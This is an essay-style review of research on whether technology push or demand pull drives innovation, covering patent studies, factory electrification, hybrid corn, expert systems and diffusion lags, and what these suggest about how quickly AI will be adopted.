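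IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the shorter window on the grounds that the number of events fell sharply towards its earliest years, when it should have risen if Hindsight had cut off a large body of older science. This check is reasonable but not conclusive, because most of Hindsight's events were technological, and their decline could hide an earlier peak in science. The teams also had about three months per system and relied on old files and people's memories, which would have made older events harder to find. The magazine argues more persuasively that even if TRACES was right about innovations of the 1960s, later engineering may have depended less on new basic science.

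The projects also chose very different things to trace, and neither sample shows how innovations in general begin. Hindsight began with equipment that a well-funded buyer had ordered, which helps explain why much of the work behind it had a military purpose. Two of the five TRACES innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are themselves scientific tools.

Counting events also hides differences in their importance. Hindsight gave the transistor the same weight as a minor improvement to a component, although the transistor transformed nearly everything that used electronics. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers against treating the results as a judgment on fundamental science, and said that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Both agencies also had budgets to defend. An early draft of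 Hindsight called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", but the passage was reworded after science agencies expressed concern.

One of Hindsight's less famous findings doesn't clearly support either technology push or demand pull. Four bodies of science contributed to many of the weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of the research in each was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew what problems design engineers faced. Demand therefore influenced the choice of research problems, even though no one had ordered a product.

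### Testing Mowery and Rosenberg's critique

By the late 1970s, the pull studies had begun to influence policy, and Mowery and Rosenberg worried that governments would use them to justify cutting basic research. As noted earlier, their 1979 review of eight studies complained that researchers confused needs with demand. They also objected that the studies asked different questions, so similar headline figures didn't confirm one another. They criticized researchers for selecting successes, leaving out basic research and drawing conclusions that their own results did not support. Some had studied military procurement, which Mowery and Rosenberg considered invalid as evidence about markets.

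The Myers and Marquis study is a good test of the critique because its main result depends heavily on definitions. The 75% of innovations it classes as responses to demand include the 30% that began with manufacturing factors. Suppose a factory switches to a cheaper way of casting a part, and its customers neither ask for the change nor notice it. This could count as pull because the factory wanted lower costs, but the market for the part had not changed. If all the manufacturing cases are like this one, excluding them lowers pull from 75% to 45%.

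Even the 45% would fail Mowery and Rosenberg's demand-curve test. A manager may remember customers asking for a quieter pump, but the interview doesn't show whether demand had grown or whether customers had wanted quiet pumps for 20 years and a new bearing had made them possible.

Part of the study's evidence holds up despite the critique. Only about a fifth of the innovations began mainly with a technical opportunity, and reclassifying the manufacturing cases would raise that figure only if some of them had really begun with new technology. Myers and Marquis also found that most of the information needed to solve the technical problems was already widely available. The innovations they studied were mostly minor, and it is plausible that minor improvements built on familiar knowledge often start with a customer or a production problem.

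Mowery and Rosenberg thought that both technology push and demand pull mattered, and they did not claim to have proved technology push. Chidamber and Kon point out that the measure of demand Mowery and Rosenberg proposed is hard to apply. Few firms know what their demand curve looked like before an innovation, let alone how it moved.

### Why the design of a study predicts its answer

Chidamber and Kon noticed that the studies supporting pull mostly looked back at individual projects inside firms, while those supporting push used long case histories or data on whole industries and countries. They concluded that the research design largely determined the result. The table adds Hindsight and TRACES, which were not among their eight studies, and Schmookler's work on patents.

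| Study | Unit | Period or cases covered | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and Marquis | Innovations at firms | Recent successes | Pull |
| Langrish and colleagues | Innovations at firms | Recent award winners | Mostly pull |
| SAPPHO | Pairs of innovations | Successes and failures | Understanding users matters |
| Hindsight | Weapons systems | Research since 1945 | Pull |
| TRACES | Major innovations | Research since the 1850s | Push |
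| Casey on corn syrup | One innovation | 1932 to 1972 | Push |
| Pavitt for the OECD | Industries and 20 countries | 25 years | Pull for small improvements, push for national progress |
| Schmookler | Industries | Mainly 1936 to 1950 | Pull |

One reason for the pattern is that the studies sampled successful innovations. Suppose firms start 100 projects because of a new technical possibility, of which 10 succeed, and 100 because of a customer's problem, of which 40 succeed. A survey of the 50 successes would find that 80% began with a customer's problem, although only half of all the projects did, because those projects succeeded more often. Managers short of money may also cancel the most speculative research first, so that some technology-push projects end before anyone records them, even as failures.

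Interviews add another bias. Chidamber and Kon suspect that managers prefer to credit a success to having read the market well. Managers are also more likely to remember last year's meeting with a customer than the scientific paper that made the product possible 15 years earlier. Utterback estimated that eight to fifteen years usually passed between the information that stimulated an innovation and its use. A study that looks back only a few years is therefore more likely to find the customer meeting than the scientific paper.

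The choice of unit of analysis can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose one scientific advance creates a new kind of component, which firms then use in 99 products requested by customers. A survey that counted the component and the products as 100 innovations would find that 99% came from pull. A historian of the whole industry would call its development a case of push, because none of the products would exist without the advance. Chidamber and Kon favour this sort of reconciliation, in which a few push innovations make many smaller, market-led ones possible.

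Chidamber and Kon's rule has exceptions, such as Schmookler, who used industry data and still found pull. Eight studies are also a small sample, and Chidamber and Kon had sorted them by conclusion before comparing their designs. Hindsight and TRACES provide some independent support, since both traced finished technologies backwards and their disagreement largely matches the difference in how far back they looked. A study's design clearly influences its answer but doesn't fully determine it.

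### Patents and the size of the market

Statistical researchers find a measure of demand and check whether invention follows it, rather than asking anyone to name the origin of an innovation. Schmookler's railway figures, described earlier, compared different years. In later work, published in 1966, he compared up to 23 industries. Scherer explains how Schmookler tried to separate demand from knowledge in that work.

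Schmookler sorted patents on production equipment by the industry that would use them. A machinery maker's patent for a new loom, for example, would count under textiles. Differences in equipment spending accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents between industries, and an industry that spent twice as much had about twice as many patents. If technical knowledge alone determined what people invented, there would be little reason for an industry's patents to match its spending.

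Schmookler then sorted a different sample of patents, from large corporations, by the industry that produced them. The link with sales was only about half as strong, at 43%. He attributed the weaker link to differences in knowledge. Chemical and electronics firms could draw on richer science, so they produced more inventions per dollar of sales, many of them for customers in other industries.

Scherer repeated Schmookler's analysis with 245 manufacturing industries. Four students read the specifications of 15,112 patents issued to 443 large American corporations in 1976 and 1977, and recorded where each invention came from and who was likely to use it. The analysis of users was limited to the 8,875 inventions with specific industrial uses. Investment explained 54% of the variation in patents on production equipment, which is substantial but well below Schmookler's figure. Doubling an industry's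 investment went with about 60% more equipment patents. For patents on industrial materials, purchases of materials explained only 15% of the variation.

Knowledge also mattered a great deal. When Scherer sorted patents by the industry that produced them, sales alone explained 24% of the variation. Before running any analysis, Scherer had divided the industries into seven groups by how rich their scientific knowledge seemed. Letting the number of patents per dollar of sales differ between these groups raised the figure to 81%. Results were very similar for R&D spending, so the difference wasn't just that some industries patent more readily.

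The 81% concerns which industries produce inventions and the 54% concerns which industries receive them, so comparing the two figures does not show that push matters more than pull. Firms with rich knowledge can do much of the inventing while the prospect of sales influences whom they invent for. However, car assembly, car parts and steel attracted far fewer specialised inventions than their heavy investment would predict.

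The direction of cause is harder to establish, because investment might attract inventors but a promising invention might also persuade an industry to invest. In Schmookler's railway data, turns in patenting tended to follow turns in investment, which favoured demand pull. In Scherer's data, inventions most closely matched investment in 1974, about when they were made, though investment in earlier years fitted nearly as well. Scherer suggested that the closer match in 1974 might be chance, or that corporate inventors had anticipated demand before it fully appeared.

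### Drug markets and 307 industries

In a 2004 study of American drugs, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the age of the population to separate the effect of demand on invention from the effect of invention on demand. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs taken mainly by the young shrank and the market for those taken in middle age grew. New drugs could not have caused these shifts in demand, which came from births decades earlier. More new drugs appeared in the categories whose markets were growing. In his work on wind power, Gregory Nemet similarly uses changes in demand that come from government support for buyers.

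This is much better evidence of pull than interviews, but it applies where companies already have some idea how to make the product. People wanted a cure for tuberculosis just as badly in 1850 as in 1940, but companies could not have developed streptomycin before anyone understood antibiotics, however large the market. Market size helps explain how companies divide their effort among feasible drugs, but it explains less about when a new class of drug becomes feasible.

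Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, used data on 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012 and reached a different conclusion. Hötte linked the industries by the goods they bought from each other and by the patents they cited. These links let Hötte follow a change from one industry to another and look for push and pull within markets, within inventions, and between the two.

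| | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Between inventions and markets | More patents in an industry are followed by growth in its sales | Growth in an industry's sales is followed by more patents |
| Among markets | Growth among suppliers is followed by growth among their customers | Growth among customers is followed by growth among their suppliers |
| Among inventions | New patents are followed by more patents in the industries that cite them | Greater use of an industry's patents is followed by more patents in that industry |

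Growth in a customer's market counted as demand only if the customer provided at least 5% of the supplier's revenue. For example, growth in phones would count as demand for batteries if phone manufacturers provided 8% of a battery maker's revenue, but not if they provided 3%.

Hötte found that industries grew faster and patented more when the industries whose inventions they built on had been inventive. Growth among suppliers also tended to help their customers, though less consistently. These push effects were strongest after 2000. There was no evidence that demand pull drove growth or invention, and when other industries used an industry's patents more, that industry went on to produce slightly fewer new ones. Demand did seem to affect how industries produced, since those that became more important as suppliers employed more labour and used less capital. Push was associated with a shift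 from production work to other jobs.

Hötte identifies demand pull mainly by whether sales growth or patents come first, which can be misleading when firms look ahead. If a manufacturer expects orders for electric motors to triple in five years and starts patenting improvements now, the patents will come before the sales. This would look like push in the data, although the expected orders prompted the research. Scherer suspected the same anticipation in the patents of the 1970s. Sales growth is also an imperfect measure of demand, since it can come from a lower price as easily as from buyers wanting the product more.

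Earlier statistical studies are inconclusive. According to Hötte, a 1995 study by Geroski and Walters found that manufacturing output affected innovation over the business cycle but not the reverse. Walsh's history of the chemical industry (1984) described breakthroughs that created markets, which then prompted smaller improvements. Jaffe (1988) could not separate the effects of push and pull on productivity growth. Hötte's own results cover only American manufacturing and rely on patents, which are a poor measure of how widely an invention is used.

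### Forecasting from 1.74 million component records

All the studies discussed so far explain innovations that had already happened. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) set a harder test by asking whether information about products on sale helps predict the next technical advance. They combined the catalogues of DigiKey and Mouser, two large distributors of electronic components, into a dataset of 1,739,040 product records.

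A "capability" in their study is a measurable property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. Its frontier is roughly the level reached by the best 1% of products in any year so far. An advance is a rise of at least 26% in the frontier since the previous year with enough data. For properties where lower is better, such as leakage current, the direction is reversed.

In 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong selected for close study, 49 of 63 episodes of rapid improvement lasted a single year. When they followed an advance for two more years, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average. Few products were near the frontier, and in the typical capability only 1.5% of records reached at least three quarters of the frontier level. Some of this pattern comes from the method, since the frontier can never fall and a gap in the data can make several years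 of gradual progress look like one jump.

The forecasting test covered 204 capabilities. The basic model used four facts about a capability's own history: how much its frontier had recently moved, how much the best products of each year had changed, how long ago the last advance was, and how high the frontier stood. The larger model added 20 indicators from the product market, including the number of products, the turnover of leading manufacturers, the gap between leading and typical products, the progress of the closest challenger, and recent advances in related capabilities. For each year from 2005 to 2023, both models estimated the chance of an advance after training only on data from earlier years.

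The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how often it gave a higher rank to a capability that advanced than to one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model with the extra indicators scored 0.042 lower on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.015 to 0.074, and it did worse in 15 of the 19 years. In 2009, adding the indicators lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.28, but that year had only four advances. Without the two worst years, the average drop was still 0.024, and a more flexible statistical method gave much the same result.

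The larger model was also overconfident. Advances followed in 10.7% of the 122 cases to which it gave a 20% to 30% chance, and in 10% of the 40 cases to which it gave a 30% to 40% chance. Since about 11% of all cases were advances, a forecaster would have done as well by ignoring these higher estimates and using the average.

The basic model did not predict well either. Its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.098, against 0.105 for the larger model. Giving every case an 11% chance would also have scored about 0.098, although nobody could have known the exact average rate in advance. Both models therefore struggled to predict advances, and the result is not evidence that a technology's own momentum makes advances predictable.

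It also does not show that demand is irrelevant, because the added indicators measure demand poorly. The catalogues contain no data on sales, prices paid or buyers. Each listing counts once, regardless of how many units the manufacturer sold. A manufacturer's "share" is its share of listings, so a firm that offers the same chip in many versions can look more important than one with a single bestseller. A large number of products might reflect strong demand, or just a technology that is easy to vary.

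M'Hamdi and Jeong use a simple calculation to show what is missing. It resembles the threshold model, except that it asks how large an improvement must be before replacing an old component is worthwhile:

minimum improvement = (ρ + δ) × (c + F/N) / w

Here w is the yearly value of one unit of improvement, ρ is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which the benefit fades. Switching costs c for each component, plus a fixed redesign cost F spread over N devices. Suppose that w is $2, ρ and δ add up to 0.5, c is $1 and F is $1 million. A company making 10,000 devices needs an improvement of about 25 units to justify switching, but one making 10 million needs only about 0.3. The component's catalogue entry would be the same in both cases, although the first company needs almost a hundred times as much improvement.

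The frontier also reflects commercial judgement, so it is not a pure measure of push. It includes only products that companies chose to sell and omits laboratory breakthroughs that nobody thought worth manufacturing. For some capabilities, products below the frontier changed while the frontier did not. In nine years when the frontier for reprogrammable chip size did not advance, the typical size among the lower three quarters of products fell by about 36% a year on average. Manufacturers may have been serving buyers who wanted smaller chips, but the catalogues can't confirm this.

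The poor result also has statistical reasons. The earliest forecasts relied on as few as 55 past cases, and many of the market indicators had missing values. Adding 20 noisy measures to a small sample can make predictions worse even if some of the measures are informative. M'Hamdi and Jeong propose using language models to extract prices, orders and redesign costs from dated company documents, with checks against real market data. They warn that a model's training data might include which advances later occurred, which would make its forecasts of the past look better than they should.

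### What carries over to AI adoption

The lessons about research design apply most directly to AI. A sample of successful AI projects will make customer needs look decisive if companies quietly drop the experiments that began with an impressive demonstration. Managers who are asked why they bought an AI system will probably name a business problem, even if they had the problem for years and acted only when a new model could solve it. Asking when the problem began and what they had tried before would separate the influence of the need from that of the new technology better than asking for a single main reason.

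The link between market size and invention probably carries over to AI products. A developer choosing between two equally feasible tools has a reason to build the one for the industry that would spend more. But car and steel firms received few specialised inventions for their size, so the industries with the largest budgets may not get the best AI products.

The percentages from these studies do not apply to AI deployment. Langrish's 65% describes the origins of award-winning British innovations, not the share of AI use that will come from existing needs. Myers and Marquis included some technologies that firms had adopted from elsewhere, but they studied what prompted successful changes and had no comparable record of firms that decided against making a change.

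The component records also don't imply that most AI use will stay far behind the frontier, even though few of the products in them were close to it. Old parts stay in a catalogue for customers who would have to redesign a circuit to replace them, while a company that rents an AI model online can sometimes switch to a better one by changing a line of code. Where the model is part of a hospital's approved procedures, switching may be more like redesigning the circuit. How well the component records apply to AI depends on how much work it takes to switch, which the catalogues don't record.

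None of these studies measures how quickly a technology spreads once it is on sale. Utterback noted in 1974 that there was very little research on firms' decisions to adopt innovations, and found some indication that a firm became more likely to adopt one as more of its competitors did. Evidence on the speed of adoption has to come from records of who used a technology and when, such as the diffusion histories of electricity and computers.

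## How earlier technologies spread

Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to get from a working machine to wide use. The dates in the table are approximate, because people disagree about which machine counts as the invention and how much use counts as wide.

| Technology | Core invention | Wide use | Main delays | Which side moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Thomas Newcomen's engine, 1712; James Watt's more efficient one, patented in 1769 | About 80% of the power for American factory machinery by 1900 | Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water power was cheap | Demand, from owners of flooded mines |
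| Electric power in factories | Electricity on sale in 1882; first factory motor probably in 1883 | 53% of that power by 1919 and 78% by 1929 | Old plants still worked, and few machines suited motors | Supply, from power companies looking for customers |
| Computers | Electronic computers in the 1940s; the microprocessor in 1971 | About half of American households by 2000 | High prices, then the work of changing how firms operated | Demand from the military, then supply |

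Steam required the least change from its users. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, writes that American manufacturers switched from water to steam mainly because of direct cost and because an engine could run anywhere, in any season. The engine turned the same shafts as the water wheel had, so the factory could stay much as it was.

Both demand pull and technology push helped computers spread. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because it needed artillery tables. The first commercial microprocessor began with a Japanese calculator company's order to Intel, which designed a general-purpose chip for the job and then looked for other customers. About 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% in 2000. Firms that bought computers often waited years for the benefits. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on a "productivity J-curve", in which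 a firm's measured productivity falls in the first years after it invests in information technology and rises later. Productivity falls at first because the firm spends on things like new processes, which take time to produce benefits.

### Why one large motor gained little

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling. Leather belts ran from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. According to Devine, the whole network rotated from morning until night no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

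The first electric factories replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the shafts lost as much energy to friction as before, and the looms still had to stand in rows beneath them.

Even a large saving in energy would have made little difference to profits, because fuel or purchased electricity was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. Better electric systems typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so the typical saving was at most about 0.75% of production costs. In plants that needed a lot of power, steam was still cheaper than electricity in 1891. As a result, Wengenroth (1993) explains in *How They Won the Market*, people selling motors where steam was already established had to find something electricity could do that steam could not. Printers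 were among the first to buy, because they needed cleanliness and steady speeds. Printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all factory motor capacity in 1889.

### Separate motors and new layouts

In the 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors. A manager could now shut down one department while the others kept running, or put a workshop in a wing that a line shaft could not easily reach.

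The next step was "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. This usually cost more to install. If ten machines each need 5 horsepower at their peak but seldom peak together, separate motors need a total capacity of 50 horsepower, while a single shared motor might need only 7 to 10.

The extra expense let managers arrange machines in the order of the work instead of by their distance from a shaft. Overhead cranes could move materials through space once filled by belts, and workers had better light and cleaner air. Reports collected in 1901 often put the increase in output at 20% to 30%, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures came from engineers who favoured electric drive and may describe the better cases, but even a fraction of that gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

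Many factory owners did not expect the largest benefits of electric power. One engineer at a motor company recalled that factories had bought electric equipment on a promise to cut their coal bills by 20% to 60%, then found larger savings that nobody had promised. An 1890 survey of what factory owners wanted would have recorded a wish for cheaper power and missed the technology's main use. This is one of the better historical arguments for the capability forecast, although the owners already wanted more output from the same building.

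### Why it took until the 1920s

| Year | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Typical electric arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | One motor turning the old shafts |
| 1899 | Under 5% | Old shafts, with some grouped machines |
| 1909 | 25% | Grouped machines |
| 1919 | 53% | Grouped machines, with separate motors spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | Separate motors |

The right-hand column is less certain than the shares. Nobody collected full records of how factories distributed power, so Devine inferred the sequence from engineers' debates, textbooks, machine designs and the growth of electricity supply. Some firms never made the change. A shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn line shafts in 1962.

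*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes most of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked. For example, if an existing plant makes goods for $100 a unit, and a new electric plant could make them for $85 plus $20 a unit for the building and equipment, the owner does better to keep the old plant, which is already paid for, than to spend $105 a unit. A firm starting from scratch has to pay the $20 either way, so it chooses electricity. In practice, power companies found it easier to sell to firms that were building new plants.

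Manufacturers also had to adapt their machines for separate motors, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had done so for only 30% of their products. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper after about 1914, as they built large central stations and connected them over wider areas. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

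Demand changed at about the same time. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year. After 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than they had been a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour, and the investment boom of the 1920s let them build new plants. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups.

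David and Wright attribute the 1920s surge in American manufacturing productivity to largely independent developments in electric power and the labour market. Because cheap electricity and expensive labour arrived together, the American record alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

However, electricity suppliers had acted first. The Edison company promoted motors in the 1880s because its generators powered lighting at night and had spare capacity during the day. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. Two decades later, manufacturers were still debating when each machine should have its own motor.

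### Hybrid corn and local profit

Hybrid corn makes it easier to separate supply from demand, because one breeding method became available to a whole country but was worth more in some places than in others. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted S-curves to records from American states and farming districts, then compared when adoption began in each area, how fast it rose and where it levelled off.

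By 1918, plant breeders had a practical way to produce hybrid corn seed, but they had to develop separate varieties for each locality. Parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that level until after 1948. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows that Alabama's farmers adopted hybrids later mostly because they had no good seed to buy. Southern research stations produced few useful hybrids before the mid-1940s, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit. The rank correlation between the density of an area's corn market and the date the companies arrived was 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. Farmers could not adopt hybrids until suitable seed was available, and expected demand largely determined where companies supplied it.

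Once seed was available, the speed of adoption depended mainly on what farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so they added more bushels on good land. A 15% improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre where the usual yield is 50, but only 3 where it is 20. Areas with high yields and large corn farms switched faster and ended up planting a larger share of their corn land with hybrids. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, compared with 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. The threshold model described earlier would predict this pattern.

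Griliches acknowledged that farmers on poor corn land were usually poor themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether low profits, low incomes or poor schooling slowed the adoption of hybrid corn. Farmers on the western plains were not especially poor but still adopted it slowly, which helps to separate these explanations.

His design favours demand as an explanation. It compares districts in the same period, which holds much of the science constant, so local profit explains more of the difference between them. A comparison of 1900 with 1940 would have favoured technology push, because no farmer could have bought the seed at any price in 1900.

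Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes the first part of the story. In trials on Iowa farms between 1926 and 1940, hybrids yielded at least 1% more than ordinary corn in 164 of 166 comparisons. But higher yields did not necessarily mean higher profits, because farmers had to keep buying hybrid seed, whereas they could save ordinary seed from their own harvest. Sutch argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936, and that Griliches's sources for the 15% to 20% figure did not cover the early 1930s. He credits early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. Henry Wallace, who headed the department, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then showed farmers that some hybrids survived dry weather better.

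If Sutch is right, Iowa farmers began adopting hybrids because suppliers promoted them, before the profits were clear. This would weaken Griliches's account of the first few years more than his account of later regional differences. Hybrids also kept improving. Among the varieties that Pioneer, Wallace's company, introduced over 55 years, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre per year of release, although the varieties needed fertiliser and machinery to reach their full yields.

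### The expert systems that companies abandoned

Expert systems were an earlier form of AI that companies bought in the 1980s. Developers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules, which a program applied to tasks such as finding a fault in a machine. By 1987 some consultants were telling clients that they had only a limited time to gain an advantage from the technology. Forecasters predicted a $4 billion market, but it turned out to be roughly a tenth of that.

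Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced by telephone the owners of systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of the systems or let them fall out of use, and about a third were still thriving. The true share may have been lower, because systems whose owners had closed or forgotten them would have been harder to trace.

Many of these systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, or priorities changed, not because of technical or economic failure. Suppose a system saves $150,000 a year but needs a developer paid $100,000 a year to keep its rules up to date. If the developer leaves and nobody else understands the rules, the saving soon disappears. The simplest threshold model counts integration cost once, when the firm adopts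 the system, but much of the cost of these systems recurred every year.

Other surveys disagree about how common expert systems were. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports that British organisations made very little use of them, often only for routine work. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. The second survey relied on publications, and people tend to write up a system while it is new and working, so its count may include systems that companies had since dropped without reporting it.

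Forecasts based only on technology push or only on demand pull would have done badly here, because many of the systems worked and their owners had cared enough about the problem to pay for a solution. Today's language models remove part of the work, since the developer updates the model and nobody has to write out a specialist's knowledge as thousands of rules. But a firm that connects a model to its own records still has to maintain the connections, the instructions and the checks on its output. A survey that records only whether a firm has adopted AI would miss any later decision to stop.

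### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Countries differ both in how soon they get a technology and in how much they use it. One country might get telephones 20 years late and then install as many lines for the size of its economy as the leaders, while another might get them right away but never install more than half as many. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates these two differences by comparing the growth curves of 25 technologies in 139 countries. In their model, a late arrival moves a country's curve sideways, while less intensive use moves it down.

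Comin and Mestieri estimated that new technologies reached countries with an average lag of 42 years. Over two centuries, the lags in poor countries moved closer to those in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. On average, intensity outside a group of rich, mostly Western countries was 47% of the level inside it. Over the same two centuries, average income in the rich group rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times the level elsewhere. When they put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in the spread of technology accounted for about 75% of the increase in the income gap. Late arrival was the most important factor in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use was the most important in the twentieth.

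Late arrival may be a problem of supply, but a lack of demand is a doubtful explanation for low intensity, because the estimates already adjust for the effect of a country's income on its demand for technology. The remaining gap in intensity could come from taxes, scarce credit, political opposition or missing complements, such as roads for trucks. Comin and Mestieri do not try to determine which mattered most.

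More recent data suggest that new technologies now reach countries much sooner. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average lag between invention and adoption fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Developing economies still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies did, although the gap showed signs of narrowing for the newest group. Some of the fall in the lag may occur because the data can't yet include long lags for recent technologies, such as a country adopting a 2005 invention in 2045.

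In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of a technology does not follow the usual S-curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses it. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to the number of AI users therefore has little reason to expect hours of use to follow the same curve. They also found that countries rank in a similar order by level of adoption across technologies, so a country's record with earlier technologies should help predict its use of AI.

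### Skills, institutions and who gains

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely than by inventing it. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguishes the ability to produce breakthroughs (innovation capacity) from the ability to spread them through the economy (diffusion capacity). He cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge from abroad.

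Ding's main historical example is machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. In the Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he says that Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically in the late nineteenth century and built very sophisticated tools, but American firms adopted machine tools across more industries. Ding attributes this to engineering education and to close links between colleges and industry. The Morrill Act funded new universities that had to teach the "mechanical arts", and within a few decades their number rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained many but taught them more theory than practice.

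In terms of the threshold model, a large supply of ordinary engineers lowers integration cost for every firm that wants to adopt. If two countries had the same technology and the same need but different supplies of engineers, adoption would still differ.

Ding compared China's capacity for innovation with its capacity for diffusion by dividing the indicators in a 2020 innovation index into two groups. China's average rank was 13.8 on the innovation indicators, close to the United States at 11.9, but 47.2 on the diffusion indicators, where the United States averaged 26.9. Over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese share.

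These figures are old, and some measure diffusion capacity only loosely. To compare AI education, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. That count is a better measure of where research takes place than of how many ordinary engineers a country trains. He also told the Senate that Chinese language models were years behind, but by late 2026 the gap was months. This does not refute his main argument that a country can catch up in models without catching up in use. Ding limits the argument to long-run economic growth and accepts that breakthroughs may matter more for military power or control of supply chains.

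AI might need fewer specialists than machine tools did, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language. Institutions would still matter where the obstacle to adoption is a hospital's approval process or a small firm's poor records.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ding said in 2022 that if AI followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, its effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear. The history of electricity doesn't show which starting date to use for AI. Four decades from the first commercial expert systems, around 1980, would be the 2020s. Starting from the deep learning advances of the 2010s would give the 2050s, and starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would give the 2060s.

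There are also very few clear cases of general-purpose technologies. Some economists have compiled long lists of them that include lasers and the factory system, but David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggest that some entries belong to larger changes already on the list. With only three or four clear cases, each affected by its own wars, laws and labour markets, an average delay means little.

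The cases are also all successes, as are most of those in the innovation surveys. A forecaster could use them to estimate how long success takes, but not how likely it is. In 1987, expert systems would have been a reasonable candidate for the list.

The strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster is that most of its delivery network already exists. An electric factory needed a power station, a line to the building, motors, and machines that could use them. An office worker can reach an AI model through a computer and an internet connection the firm already has. Suppliers still have to build data centres, but one data centre can serve customers in many countries. The shorter lags found by Fink and colleagues fit this argument. AI may also do some of the integration work itself, as Second Thoughts suggests.

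Getting hold of the technology was seldom the slowest part. Detroit Edison offered free installation, but factory owners still had to redesign their factories. More than half of factory power was electric by 1919, yet most of the productivity gain came in the following decade. Many firms later got the internet over telephone lines they already had, but some still had to settle conflicts that software could not remove. Agrawal and colleagues describe research finding that insurance companies moved online faster when they were integrated with their sales agents. Other insurers had to worry that agents would sell rivals' policies to customers who came through the insurer's website.

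Agrawal and colleagues also cite Timothy Bresnahan, who argued in 2020 that only information technology companies had gained much productivity from AI. Companies such as Google and Amazon already had the data and could change their processes quickly. The argument predates today's language models, but it gives a reason to expect uneven progress across industries even when everyone can buy the same system.

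Both sides can be right if they are forecasting different things. The argument about networks applies mainly to first use, and the reply applies to reorganised work. The lags between countries, which fell from 50 years to 15, measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long its firms take to change. It would therefore be a mistake to shrink the 45 years that factory electrification took by the same proportion, to 13.5 years.

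During electrification, power companies sold most easily to firms with no old plant to protect. A new accounting firm that designs its work around AI is in a similar position. This suggests that industries where new firms can win customers quickly may reorganise without waiting for established firms to change. Hospitals and banks will probably take longer, because they are harder to start and have more approved procedures to replace.

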